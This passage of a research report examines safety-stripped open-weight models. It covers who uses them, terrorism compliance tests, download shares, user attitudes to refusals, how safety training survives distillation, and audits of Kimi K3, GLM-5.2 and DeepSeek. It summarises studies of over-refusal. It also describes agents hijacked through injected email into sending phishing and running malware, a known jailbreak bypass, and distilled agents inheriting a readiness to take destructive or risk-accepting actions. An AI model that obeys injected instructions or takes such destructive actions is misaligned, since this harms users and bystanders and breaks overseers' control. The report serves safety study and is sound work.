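Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told NPR that AI is an information tool like a search engine, and that criminals use it as they use other tools. If unrestricted models were available only to the powerful, he said, this would "lock in power structures forever".

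He is partly right about who has access. OpenAI made helpful-only versions of GPT-4o that the public could not use, and other laboratories can do the same. Refusals can also favour whoever makes the rules. In Pattison and Manuali's tests, ordinary models usually refused to help people get around unjust or illegitimate rules, so a person resisting an illegitimate authority might have good reason to want a model that would help.

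Uncensored models give ordinary people more power than they would otherwise have, but governments and large companies keep their advantage. They can also remove safety training from open-weight models, and can run them on far more hardware than a hobbyist has. They may also have access to stronger models that aren't public. Wider access also gives more power to some people who should not have it. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to counter terrorists' use of the internet, worries that AI already lets small violent groups do things that once required an intelligence service.

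Dissidents may need help with publishing anonymously or learning about history that the state censors. They are much less likely to need help with a weapon that could kill thousands. Weidmann's argument is therefore a good reason to object when a model refuses the first kind of request, but Heretic is designed to suppress both kinds of refusal.

### Crime

The clearest evidence of criminal interest comes from underground forums. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three forums and found 32 that involved models they classed as uncensored. Twenty of these promoted applications for purposes such as erotic role-play, hacking and writing malicious code. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for the criminal chatbots that others were selling. The listings show that criminals use these models and teach one another about them, but they don't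 measure how many crimes followed.

Even here, uncensoring wasn't always necessary. The sellers of WormGPT, one of the best-known criminal chatbots, said it ran on GPT-J-6B, an early base model that had no safety training to remove.

Ten of the 52 websites run by legal businesses offered help with hacking or malicious code. Lin and colleagues also examined 229 applications on GitHub. They judged most benign and classed only 14 as malicious, all for explicit role-play or storytelling. That label is debatable, since sexual fiction about adults is legal in many countries. 10a Labs classed a larger share of its sample as malicious, but used a different definition.

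Some sexual role-play is indefensible. News reports found that Muah.AI hosted prompts for role-play involving child sexual abuse. The service prohibits such prompts and has begun to remove them, but some users have tried to disguise them. Lin and colleagues identified two of the service's models as renamed versions of Dolphin, based on discussions among its users. This is an unusually clear link between named uncensored models and a service with serious documented abuse, but it doesn't prove that Dolphin produced any particular conversation, because subscribers could also choose ordinary models such as GPT-4.

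Other reports are less certain. A member of a chat room that supported Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building in the United States, but the claim is unverified and didn't name a model. A user of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to someone who wanted to make scam calls, but that person may not have used it. NPR describes both reports as anecdotal.

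Some of the most serious documented cases of misuse involve popular chatbots with their guardrails in place, which people have used to plan mass violence and to generate sexual images of children. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people used AI for operational help. These involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The published total doesn't separate stripped models from ordinary ones, so those deaths can't be attributed to uncensored models. It also doesn't show that the attacks would have failed without AI.

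The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that stripped models are rarely used for violence. A company that runs a chatbot may have logs that police can obtain, but someone who runs a model at home leaves a record only on their own machine, if at all. Court cases also lag months or years behind the events, and stripping models only became very easy in late 2025.

### How stripped models respond to terrorists' requests

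Controlled tests can show what requests a stripped model will comply with, even when nobody knows who uses it. In a 2026 pilot run by Tech Against Terrorism and described in *Guardrails Under Test*, one of the two stripped models complied with 89 percent of the harmful requests and the other with 100 percent.

Each request in the test was a single message, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal, so a persistent user could probably get ordinary models to comply more often. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism that the testers had listed. Its two stripped models are too few to represent thousands, though Sokhansanj also found high compliance in a larger sample, using different requests.

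Removing safety training made the biggest difference where ordinary safeguards were strongest. Overall, the 27 models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with around two-thirds of requests about planning, autonomous operations and avoiding detection. A terrorist could often get that second kind of help from an ordinary model just by asking.

### Is the information available anyway?

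A common objection is that a determined person could find the same material with a search engine, so an uncensored model would save them some time but not make them much more dangerous. This objection has some force, because models learn largely from public text and doing something is often harder than learning how.

Tech Against Terrorism tried to test this. For each request, it had an AI system run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could find in a similar amount of time. The testers then compared the model's answer with that material. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond what the searches found. Nine gave instructions that the testers judged accurate and usable.

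This is better than asserting that AI is dangerous, but it leaves a lot open. A model counted if it gave even one such answer, so the figures don't show how often models gave them. The result also depends on how good the searches were, since a patient expert might have found more. Nobody tested whether a person could carry out the instructions, and such a test would be dangerous.

The result also doesn't show that uncensoring made the difference. Only two of the tested models had been stripped, so at least thirteen of the fifteen were ordinary releases. Stripping would make such answers easier to get from a model that would otherwise refuse, but many models in this test gave them without it.

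Tech Against Terrorism's second answer to the objection is that someone drifting towards violence may be affected less by one decisive piece of information than by a long series of small things, as a model corrects their mistakes, settles their doubts and takes their plan seriously, which a web page can't do. Hunter told NPR that he had seen abliterated models respond to a bomb plan with cheerful enthusiasm, and he worried about the effect on a person with no other social contact. He was describing a demonstration rather than a study, and parents have also accused ordinary chatbots of encouraging children to harm themselves. If Hunter is right, though, checking whether a search engine could have supplied the same facts would miss much of the danger.

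## Does their popularity show that people reject inherited alignment?

The popularity of uncensored models shows that many people want fewer refusals, but it is weak evidence that people in general reject the alignment they inherit. That stronger conclusion needs three premises:

1. Many people choose uncensored versions over the originals.
2. Choosing an uncensored version means rejecting the original's alignment.
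3. The people who choose these versions are typical of everyone the model reaches.

The popularity of uncensored models is weak evidence that the public mostly doesn't want the safety training developers give models. Uncensored models have tens of millions of downloads, but that seems to be a small share of the total. The people who choose them are not typical and probably object mostly to particular refusals.

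### What share of models and downloads are uncensored?

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* counted 12,360 repositories, about 0.6 percent of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face. This percentage means very little, because hardly anyone uses most of those models. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the site's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, found that 851,000 of 1.88 million models had at least 200 downloads, and that these accounted for 97.6 percent of all downloads. Many models on the site also do tasks such as transcribing speech, and have no refusals to remove. Leaving out these unused and irrelevant models would raise the uncensored share, but a fair count would also have to leave out uncensored copies that nobody downloads.

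Downloads are a better measure. The repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* had been downloaded 43.1 million times by September 2025. The 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads, which would put the uncensored share at about 2 percent. That may be too high, because the 43.1 million comes from Hugging Face's public totals, while the 2.2 billion counts each person at most once per model per day. But the 2.2 billion also includes image generators and other models that don't chat, so the share among chat models could be higher. Some downloads don't involve a person. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small, old model from Meta as part of its automated tests.

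Comparing an uncensored version with the original model avoids some of these problems. A June 2026 listing on Hugging Face shows 22,900 downloads for one uncensored version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, roughly 1 percent of the 2 million or so that the original had soon after its release in August 2025. But the dates differ, and Hugging Face publishes both monthly and all-time counts and doesn't label which one appears in the listing. Other people have also uncensored the model, and many users get the original through repackaged copies, three of which had almost 1.5 million downloads between them in the same early period. A proper comparison would total the downloads of all uncensored versions and all copies of the original over the same months.

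Other uncensored versions are far more popular. Hugging Face listed 2.77 million downloads for one based on Qwen3.6-35B and 437,000 for one based on a small Gemma 4 model. Most ordinary models never get close to those numbers. Shares can't be calculated without matching figures for the originals, but these counts are a good reason not to treat the 1 percent for gpt-oss-20b as typical.

The definition of "uncensored" also matters a lot. Lin and colleagues counted 25 uncensored models with over a million downloads each, but the most popular, with more than 19 million, was the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1. Including it would increase the 43.1 million by almost half.

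Many people choose uncensored versions, but as of 2025 these made up at most a few percent of downloads. The share may have grown since, given how popular some of the 2026 versions are.

### Which part of the alignment do people object to?

Inherited alignment includes refusals, content policies and general good conduct, and a person can dislike one without disliking the others. Makers of uncensored models mostly target refusals. Fafuła notes that people advertise abliteration as removing refusals and changing nothing else, which would make little sense if their audience wanted to remove everything the developer had taught the model.

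This isn't conclusive, though. Users who want everything else left intact may be thinking of mathematics and coding rather than honesty. Makers of these versions often test whether an edit has damaged a model's abilities but seldom test its conduct. Still, probably few people want an assistant that lies to them. The edit can also have effects that nobody asked for, such as the increased optimism about share prices that Fafuła measured. A person who downloads such a model has not meaningfully chosen a more optimistic adviser.

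People who wanted none of the developer's alignment could often use a base model instead. Some do, but base models are poor assistants. Someone who picks an abliterated chat model keeps most of the post-training and objects to one result of it, the model's refusals.

Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models, suggest that people's objection to refusals depends on the request. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. Ordinary replies won 36 percent of the time, while refusals on ethical grounds won 8 percent, and only 4 percent against an ordinary reply. But voters penalised ethical refusals less when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal. If people objected to refusal itself, the subject of the request shouldn't make much difference.

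People dislike refusals partly because they don't get an answer. Refusals for technical reasons, such as lacking up-to-date information, also did badly in Pasch's data, winning 16 percent of the time. Nahar (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied refusals made to prevent factual errors rather than for ethical reasons. The 599 participants used an AI system that refused often, occasionally or never. They were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers, even though they recognised that the made-up answers were less accurate. Explaining the refusals helped when they were rare but not when they were frequent. Few people would conclude from the participants' dissatisfaction that they rejected accuracy as a value.

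How a model refuses also affects user satisfaction. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to imagine making requests for a good or a bad reason, then rate the replies. Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points on a seven-point scale. A partial answer, which gave general information without practical details, lowered it by 1.41 points. Some of the demand for uncensored models may therefore come from how models refuse, which a developer could improve without giving out anything more dangerous.

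Zheng and colleagues also found that participants preferred full answers even when playing someone with bad intentions. This seems to support the case for rejection, but the participants never had to choose whether a model should give real help with a crime. The requests were things like asking how vaccines work, supposedly to write a misleading speech, and the researchers had checked that every reply was harmless.

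They were also judging from the position of the person asking. Someone can be annoyed when a model refuses their request and still want models to refuse to help a stalker find them. Downloads and satisfaction ratings record only how people want their own requests to be handled.

### If a model refused only help with mass-casualty weapons

Suppose a developer released a capable model that refused only to help with weapons that could kill thousands of people. It would write erotica and murder scenes, discuss any government's crimes and help test a company's network. Who would still want to remove its safety training?

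Most people who write fiction or role-play would have no reason to remove the remaining safeguard, and neither would most security professionals or people trying to get around state censorship. These groups account for the main documented uses. Of the people left, a few might want to build such a weapon. Biologists might remove the safeguard if the model kept mistaking their research for weapons work, as some current models seem to. Safety researchers would remove it to see how easily it could be done.

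Others would object on principle. Hartford argued that a person's computer should do what its owner wants, and that argument applies equally to weapons. Some people would not believe the developer's account of what the model refuses, and some routinely remove safety training from new releases.

Stripped copies of this model would probably still appear soon after its release, but far fewer people would have a reason to download them. If that is right, most of today's downloads reflect objections to other refusals and give very little evidence about whether people want models to help with mass murder.

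Nobody has run this experiment. Producers kept uncensoring new releases even after Meta's larger Llama models had nearly stopped over-refusing, so demand might fall less than expected. But what producers did doesn't show how many users would have lost interest.

No responsible developer would release exactly this model, because it would also help with fraud, stalking and murder. Nearly everyone has reason to want models to refuse some of these requests. In a more realistic test, a developer would remove only the refusals that protect nobody, then check whether downloads of uncensored versions fell compared with those of similar models.

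### How people received gpt-oss

Many users thought OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, were too strict. The technology site Techzine found the smaller model too tightly controlled, and noted that Google's Gemma and Mistral's Small 3 almost always produced something relevant to the request. Some users complained that the gpt-oss models refused requests in casual conversation and spent most of their reasoning checking requests against OpenAI's policy.

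People also criticized gpt-oss for reasons other than refusals. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* includes a reaction from a user who thought the models did well on benchmarks but knew too little about the world to be useful. VentureBeat's *The initial reactions to OpenAI's landmark open source gpt-oss models* quotes a co-founder of Nous Research, a rival developer of open models, who called the release "a legitimate nothing burger". Another critic predicted that no good derivative models would come of it.

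Others were impressed. In *OpenAI's new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, Willison was surprised that the smaller model, which he could run on his Mac, scored 71.5 percent on a test of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI's closed o3-mini scored 77 percent. According to VentureBeat, the testing firm Artificial Analysis rated the larger model the most intelligent American open-weight model, though still behind the best Chinese ones.

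Despite the criticism and a reputation for strictness, the gpt-oss models became very popular, and the larger one was later downloaded more than 3 million times a month. This is good evidence that strong safety training doesn't always drive users away, but it isn't evidence that they like the training. A company that uses gpt-oss to sort invoices may never see a refusal. Others may have put up with refusals because the model was free and ran on hardware they already had.

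Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, found a similar trade-off in votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Closed models refused more often than open ones but had larger market shares because their answers were better. Less capable open models could compete mainly on risky requests. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that making every model follow the same refusal policy could strengthen the closed models' position by removing their competitors' advantage on those requests. People seem to weigh refusals against quality and choose differently depending on the request.

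### Are the people who choose uncensored models typical?

People who look for an uncensored model have usually run into a refusal, or expect to, and they know where to find models and how to run them. Most people who use AI don't do this. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, and weighted the results to match the country's AI users. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent and Google's Gemini for 25 percent. Both are closed services, so users can't change the models' weights.

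A survey of enthusiasts gives a different impression. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) recruited 388 people, mainly through Reddit technology forums and professional networks. The two most common frustrations were content filtering and made-up answers. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, tended to choose it for its content policy. But only 35 respondents in the main sample used Grok, and almost 80 percent of those who gave details used AI daily. In Zou's more representative sample, Grok was the main assistant for just 1.8 percent. That share is only a rough indication of how few people put a looser content policy first, because Grok isn't an uncensored model and differs from its competitors in many other ways.

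Looking only at a person's main assistant can be misleading, because many people use more than one. In Zou's survey, almost 20 percent of respondents had used Grok in the past month, about eleven times as many as relied on it most. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82 percent of active users used at least two assistants. Someone might use ChatGPT for work and an uncensored model for fiction. It would be wrong to conclude that this person has rejected alignment, or that they are satisfied with every refusal.

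People who keep the default don't necessarily support it either. Many have never thought about safety training, and many rarely see a refusal. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who switched to it from a competitor. Habit may explain this, but people who switch tools may also be harder to please.

Defaults can affect what people think is right. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, how the model replied explained about 22 percent of the variation in participants' judgments of whether the reply was ethically appropriate, while whether the imagined motive was good or bad explained 0.04 percent. If people learn what a model should do partly by watching what models do, their acceptance of today's refusals isn't an independent endorsement of them. Years of using uncensored models might make people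 less accepting of refusals.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether a refusal makes people less likely to send another message. Companies rarely run experiments on this, since they would have to answer risky requests on purpose. A model's replies are partly random, however, so it may refuse one person's request and answer a nearly identical one from somebody else. Kireyev compared what people did next in each case.

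Thirteen combinations of a model and a set of conversations had enough data for precise estimates. In seven of these, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. So refusals lead some people to stop, but many continue. Some of those who continued were trying the same request again, so continuing doesn't mean that people accept the refusal. People who leave may be annoyed, or may have no use for a conversation that can't give them what they wanted.

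### Average preferences and the harmful few

Even if nearly everyone were happy with safety training, that would say little about the danger from models without it. Suppose a model has a million users and 100 of them intend serious harm. These numbers are invented:

| | Keep the safeguards | Use a stripped version |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Users who intend serious harm | 20 | 80 |

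In the table, 99 percent of users keep the safeguards, but 80 percent of the dangerous users have a stripped version. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would think the safety training was a great success. But 9,920 of the 10,000 people with a stripped version, or 99.2 percent, intend no serious harm, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as suspects.

Popularity and danger can also change independently. If the developer fixed the original model's over-refusals and half of the harmless people went back to it, the number using a stripped version would fall from 10,000 to 5,040, but the same 80 dangerous people would still have one. If instead 20,000 more people took up role-play with the stripped version, its popularity would triple and the danger would stay the same.

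The extra harm depends on how many dangerous people use the stripped version and how much it helps each of them:

extra attacks = dangerous users of the stripped version × increase in each one's chance of success

If stripping raised each of the 80 people's chance of a successful attack from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, the expected number of extra attacks would be 80 × 0.005 = 0.4. If a more capable model raised the chance to 5 percent, the expected number would be 80 × 0.04 = 3.2. The other 9,920 users aren't part of the calculation, though they might matter indirectly, since a large harmless audience encourages people to make and publish stripped models. But all 80 could use a single published copy.

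The assumption that most dangerous people would use a stripped version could easily be wrong. Many documented cases of people using AI to plan violence involved popular chatbots with their safeguards in place. If 80 of the 100 kept the original, its refusals could hinder most of them. Safety training can be worth having even when it is easy to remove, because many people who would misuse a model are impulsive or unskilled, or never think to look for another.

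No real figures exist to replace the invented ones. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* classed a quarter of the GitHub applications it covered as explicitly malicious, but that is a share of software, not of people. One GitHub user maintains both a hacking assistant and a malware generator, which had 201 and 25 stars. Those numbers are tiny compared with a popular model's downloads, but a few capable users of such a tool could do more damage than thousands of people writing stories.

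### What evidence would settle the matter?

The best way to find out whether people reject alignment, or only some refusals, would be a discrete choice experiment. Participants choose repeatedly between products with different features, and researchers work out from the choices how much each feature matters. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used this method to study which ethical principles people want in AI systems. According to the paper, the method measures preferences more reliably than other methods because people have to give up one thing to get another. In an ordinary survey, someone can ask for a model that is both perfectly safe and never refuses.

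Zou's survey included an experiment of this kind. Six times, each person chose one of two imaginary AI subscriptions or neither. The subscriptions differed in price, whether employees could read conversations, whether the company trained on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. People would pay the most, $11.20 a month, to keep employees from reading their conversations. The experiment didn't include refusals as a feature, but a similar one could.

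If the experiment included refusals, researchers could estimate how much each feature changes a subscription's appeal. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that each extra dollar a month lowers the appeal by 0.05 and a refusal to write sexual fiction lowers it by 0.30. Avoiding that refusal would be worth 0.30 ÷ 0.05 = $6 a month to the average participant. The experiment would need separate features for refusals about sex, politics, hacking and weapons, and others for honesty and ability. The idea that people reject alignment as a whole would be much weaker if they paid to avoid refusals about fiction but also paid for honesty and for refusals about weapons. It would be much stronger if they paid to remove every kind of refusal and gave honesty no value.

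People may not act the way they answer surveys, so a test with real models would help. A hosting site could offer two versions of the same model, equal in size and speed. One would have ordinary safety training, and the other would refuse far fewer harmless requests but still refuse dangerous ones. The site could randomly vary the default version. If most people kept whichever they were given, that would suggest indifference. If they moved to the looser version from either starting point, that would show a real preference for fewer refusals. Assigning people to different refusal rates, as Nahar did, could also show how many refusals it takes before they switch.

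None of these experiments would measure the danger from the few people who intend serious harm. If there were 100 such people in a million, a survey of 2,000 would include 0.2 of them on average, and any who were included would have good reason to lie. Estimating that risk would require different evidence, such as police findings on which models offenders used, and controlled studies of how much a model with its safety training removed helps with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task.

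## Do companies and trailing laboratories keep the safety training they inherit?

Most companies that build on open-weight models probably keep whatever safety training remains after they modify the models, though hardly anyone has checked. Trailing laboratories can copy a leader's skills more easily than its refusals, so they have to do much of their safety training themselves. Their models now refuse many openly harmful requests, but most of these laboratories publish little about how they test their models.

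### How safety training passes from one model to another

A company that runs a released model unchanged gets all the safety training in the weights, but not the filters and monitoring around the developer's own service. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot both on Moonshot's service, with its filter active, and on an outside host that ran the official weights without a filter. A business that switches from Moonshot's service to that host keeps the same model but loses the filter.

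The business also has to install any later fix itself. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that a flaw in a popular model spreads to the products built on it, while a fix reaches only the developers who choose to adopt it. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is a joint document from Z.ai, a Chinese laboratory, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

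A company that fine-tunes a safety-trained model keeps much of its behaviour but may weaken its refusals, even with harmless data. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, carries a similar risk. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used harmless instructions to distil larger models into three small, safety-trained models from the same families. They then measured how often the small models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test. The rate rose from 12 to 40 percent for Meta's model, from 12 to 20 percent for Google's and from 18 to 31 percent for Alibaba's.

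Much of this loss may have little to do with the teacher. Alibaba's model lost about as much when it was fine-tuned on the same data without a teacher, as did Google's on another test. The losses were smaller when the data format left out the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, though the models then gained less in usefulness. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the format given to the student. But in the two model families where they varied the teacher's and student's formats separately, safety fell substantially only when the formats matched, so a mismatch may simply have disrupted the transfer.

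A student can also end up less safe than its teacher. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a Llama model trained only on a medical model's answers. It gave unsafe replies to 43 of 50 harmful medical requests, while the teacher gave 33 and the original Llama model gave 23. *DART* (2026) likewise reports a student that learned its teacher's reasoning but not the constraints that kept the teacher's answers safe. A likely reason is that a teacher has no need to refuse harmless questions, so training data made from its answers to them contains no refusals.

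Developers can pass on refusals if they set out to. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers made a teacher model refuse almost everything, including harmless requests, and then distilled its safety behaviour into student models that did not over-refuse. Borrowing safety examples from an unrelated model can weaken reasoning, though. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that such examples improved one small model's safety by 14.3 percentage points, but when that model supplied examples to the other, the other's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points.

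Copying a published training method transfers no behaviour. A laboratory could adopt deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for gpt-oss, but it would still have to write its own policy, train the model on it and check the result. This takes more work than copying another model's answers, but it suits a developer that wants safety training without another company's rules.

### Attitudes can pass through harmless answers

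Although refusals often get lost in distillation, other parts of a teacher model's behavior can carry over. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people when avoiding them would interfere with a task, and another copy to avoid such risks. Both copies then answered the same science and mathematics questions, and the researchers trained smaller models on only the correct answers. This training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

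The students then played an agent that had to choose between its goal and people's safety. A small Qwen model chose the safer option 31 percent of the time when trained by the risk-accepting teacher and 59 percent when trained by the risk-avoiding one. For a model from IBM, the figures were 28 and 52 percent. The effect was weaker with teachers from the French company Mistral, and one of their three students hardly changed.

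A person reading the answers would have been unlikely to notice the difference, because the two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2 percent of positions. Leaving those positions out of the training reduced the gap between the students from 28 to 20 percentage points for Qwen and from 23 to 10 for IBM's model. Later fine-tuning on safety examples made the students less cautious, while training them to prefer safer answers made them more cautious. Even after this preference training, a student of the risk-accepting teacher remained less cautious than one taught by the unmodified model.

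Agents can also acquire unsafe behavior from filtered training data. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models trained on such data became more likely to take destructive actions when their instructions were ambiguous, though they mostly still obeyed explicit prohibitions.

A laboratory that distils a well-behaved model may therefore get some of its good conduct but not its refusals. It may also pick up some of the model's bad conduct without knowing it. The researchers in both studies deliberately gave the teacher models their attitudes, so distilling an ordinary commercial model could have a smaller effect. Tang and Yen's teachers also refused harmful requests about equally often, so their experiment couldn't show whether a difference in refusals would pass to the student models.

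### What companies do with open weights

Trailing developers supply much of the safety training that small companies inherit. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80 percent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. These start-ups choose Chinese models mainly for their price, so the figure is weak evidence of what they think of the models' refusals.

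No one seems to have published a representative survey of whether companies keep, restore or remove safety training, or a broad audit of the fine-tuned models they use. Although there is no evidence here that many businesses restore safeguards, researchers have done so in some models. For example, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested six smaller models that DeepSeek had made by distilling its R1 model into Qwen and Llama models, and produced versions of R1 and the distilled models with stronger safeguards.

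Companies can also add a separate filter model that checks requests and replies. Alibaba, IBM and Meta all publish one. A filter suits a business because the business can change the rules without retraining the main model, and because fine-tuning the main model doesn't weaken the filter. But the number of published filters doesn't measure how many companies use one.

A company's incentive to keep a model's safety training depends on how it uses the model. If a company's chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice, the company may face a lawsuit, bad press and lost business. A company that uses a model to sort invoices faces little of this risk, and may have no reason to remove the safety training or to check whether fine-tuning has weakened it.

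Caution can also make a product less useful. In Tang and Yen's tests, the original Qwen3-32B took the practical action in 92 percent of scenarios that posed no risk to people, compared with 87 percent for the risk-avoiding version and 98 percent for the risk-accepting version. A manager who measured only completed tasks would choose the risk-accepting version.

Companies have a much stronger interest in safeguards that protect them directly. For example, an agent that reads email may come across a message written to hijack it. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such malicious instructions as those using leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

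Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better the following year. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked it. It also resisted an automated search for new attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed American models. A business that dislikes all refusals could still pay for a model that resists hijacking.

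### How Kimi K3 and its rivals behave as released

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test in which the model had to exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in software that Chrome uses. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent. It never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

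The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real network would probably be harder to break into.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. That is a serious weakness in a model that anyone can now download. However, the test doesn't show that American models would have refused, because the institutes had switched off those models' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure their full ability. The evaluation also covered only cyberattacks, so it doesn't show how Kimi K3 responds to questions about weapons or fraud.

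The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's shortfall on exploits. This is plausible, since a student model has trouble learning a skill that its teacher refuses to demonstrate. If so, the teacher's refusals may have left Kimi K3 worse at exploits without teaching it to refuse.

The results for GLM-5.2 help explain how a model with safety training can still assist an attack. In CAISI's tests, it refused most of 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, but none of ten longer tasks that required building an exploit step by step. Such tasks can look like ordinary security work, and defenders need help with them too. GLM-5.2 apparently learned to recognise malicious wording better than dangerous activity.

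GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models. The American models had their outer safeguards switched on, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights, so the difference can't be attributed to safety training alone, though someone choosing between the products would still encounter it.

DeepSeek's models have become better at refusing harmful requests, at least direct ones. In 2025, its most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. By May 2026, the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every harmful request made without a jailbreak in *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026). The two tests differ too much to measure the improvement, but a developer that didn't care about refusals would be unlikely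 to get the second result.

Compliance rates among smaller models vary as much by developer as by country. Tang and Yen, and Budathoki and colleagues, measured the rates below before they changed the models. SORRY-Bench is another test of how models respond to harmful requests.

| Model as released | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 4.5% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (Alibaba) | 17.7% | 36.3% |
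| Mistral Small 3.2 24B (Mistral) | 19.0% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 12.2% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B (Google) | 11.6% | 16.0% |

The first and third rows come from Tang and Yen, and the others from Budathoki and colleagues, so small differences between the two groups mean little. But Tang and Yen tested both larger models, and in their tests the one from Alibaba, a Chinese company, refused far more than the one from Mistral, a French company.

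*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that in Concordia AI's 2025 tests of models from 15 developers, only the model families of two leading laboratories, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for safeguards. A fifth of all models scored below 60. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

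### What the laboratories publish about safety

Trailing laboratories publish much less than the leaders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, but seven outside reviewers assigned the grades.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
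| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba | D- | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

These grades partly measure how much companies disclose. The reviewers relied mostly on public material and a survey, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey. A company could test carefully in private and still get a poor grade. But outsiders can't rely on tests they never see, and someone who downloads the weights has no assurance from the developer beyond the tests it publishes.

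Alibaba publishes general principles and a list of forbidden uses in *Model Governance*. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers. Z.ai also helped write the framework on open-weight risks, which recommends setting stricter triggers for safety measures before an open release, because the developer can no longer control the model afterwards. The framework leaves loss of control off its list of risks, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But according to CAISI, Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's safeguards.

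The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits Chinese companies with safety practices that domestic regulation requires, including content labels and incident reports. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says CAICT has anonymised most of the results it has reported, so buyers can't use them to choose a safer model.

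Özcan and colleagues found that laboratories differ widely in their safety practices and have no common rules for when or how to release an advanced model openly.

### Lack of will, skill, money or time?

Trailing laboratories evidently know how to train basic refusals, since DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both refuse most openly malicious requests. Making refusals robust is harder, but Struppek and colleagues found that a publicly known bypass for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked on V4 Pro, which looks more like neglect than a lack of skill.

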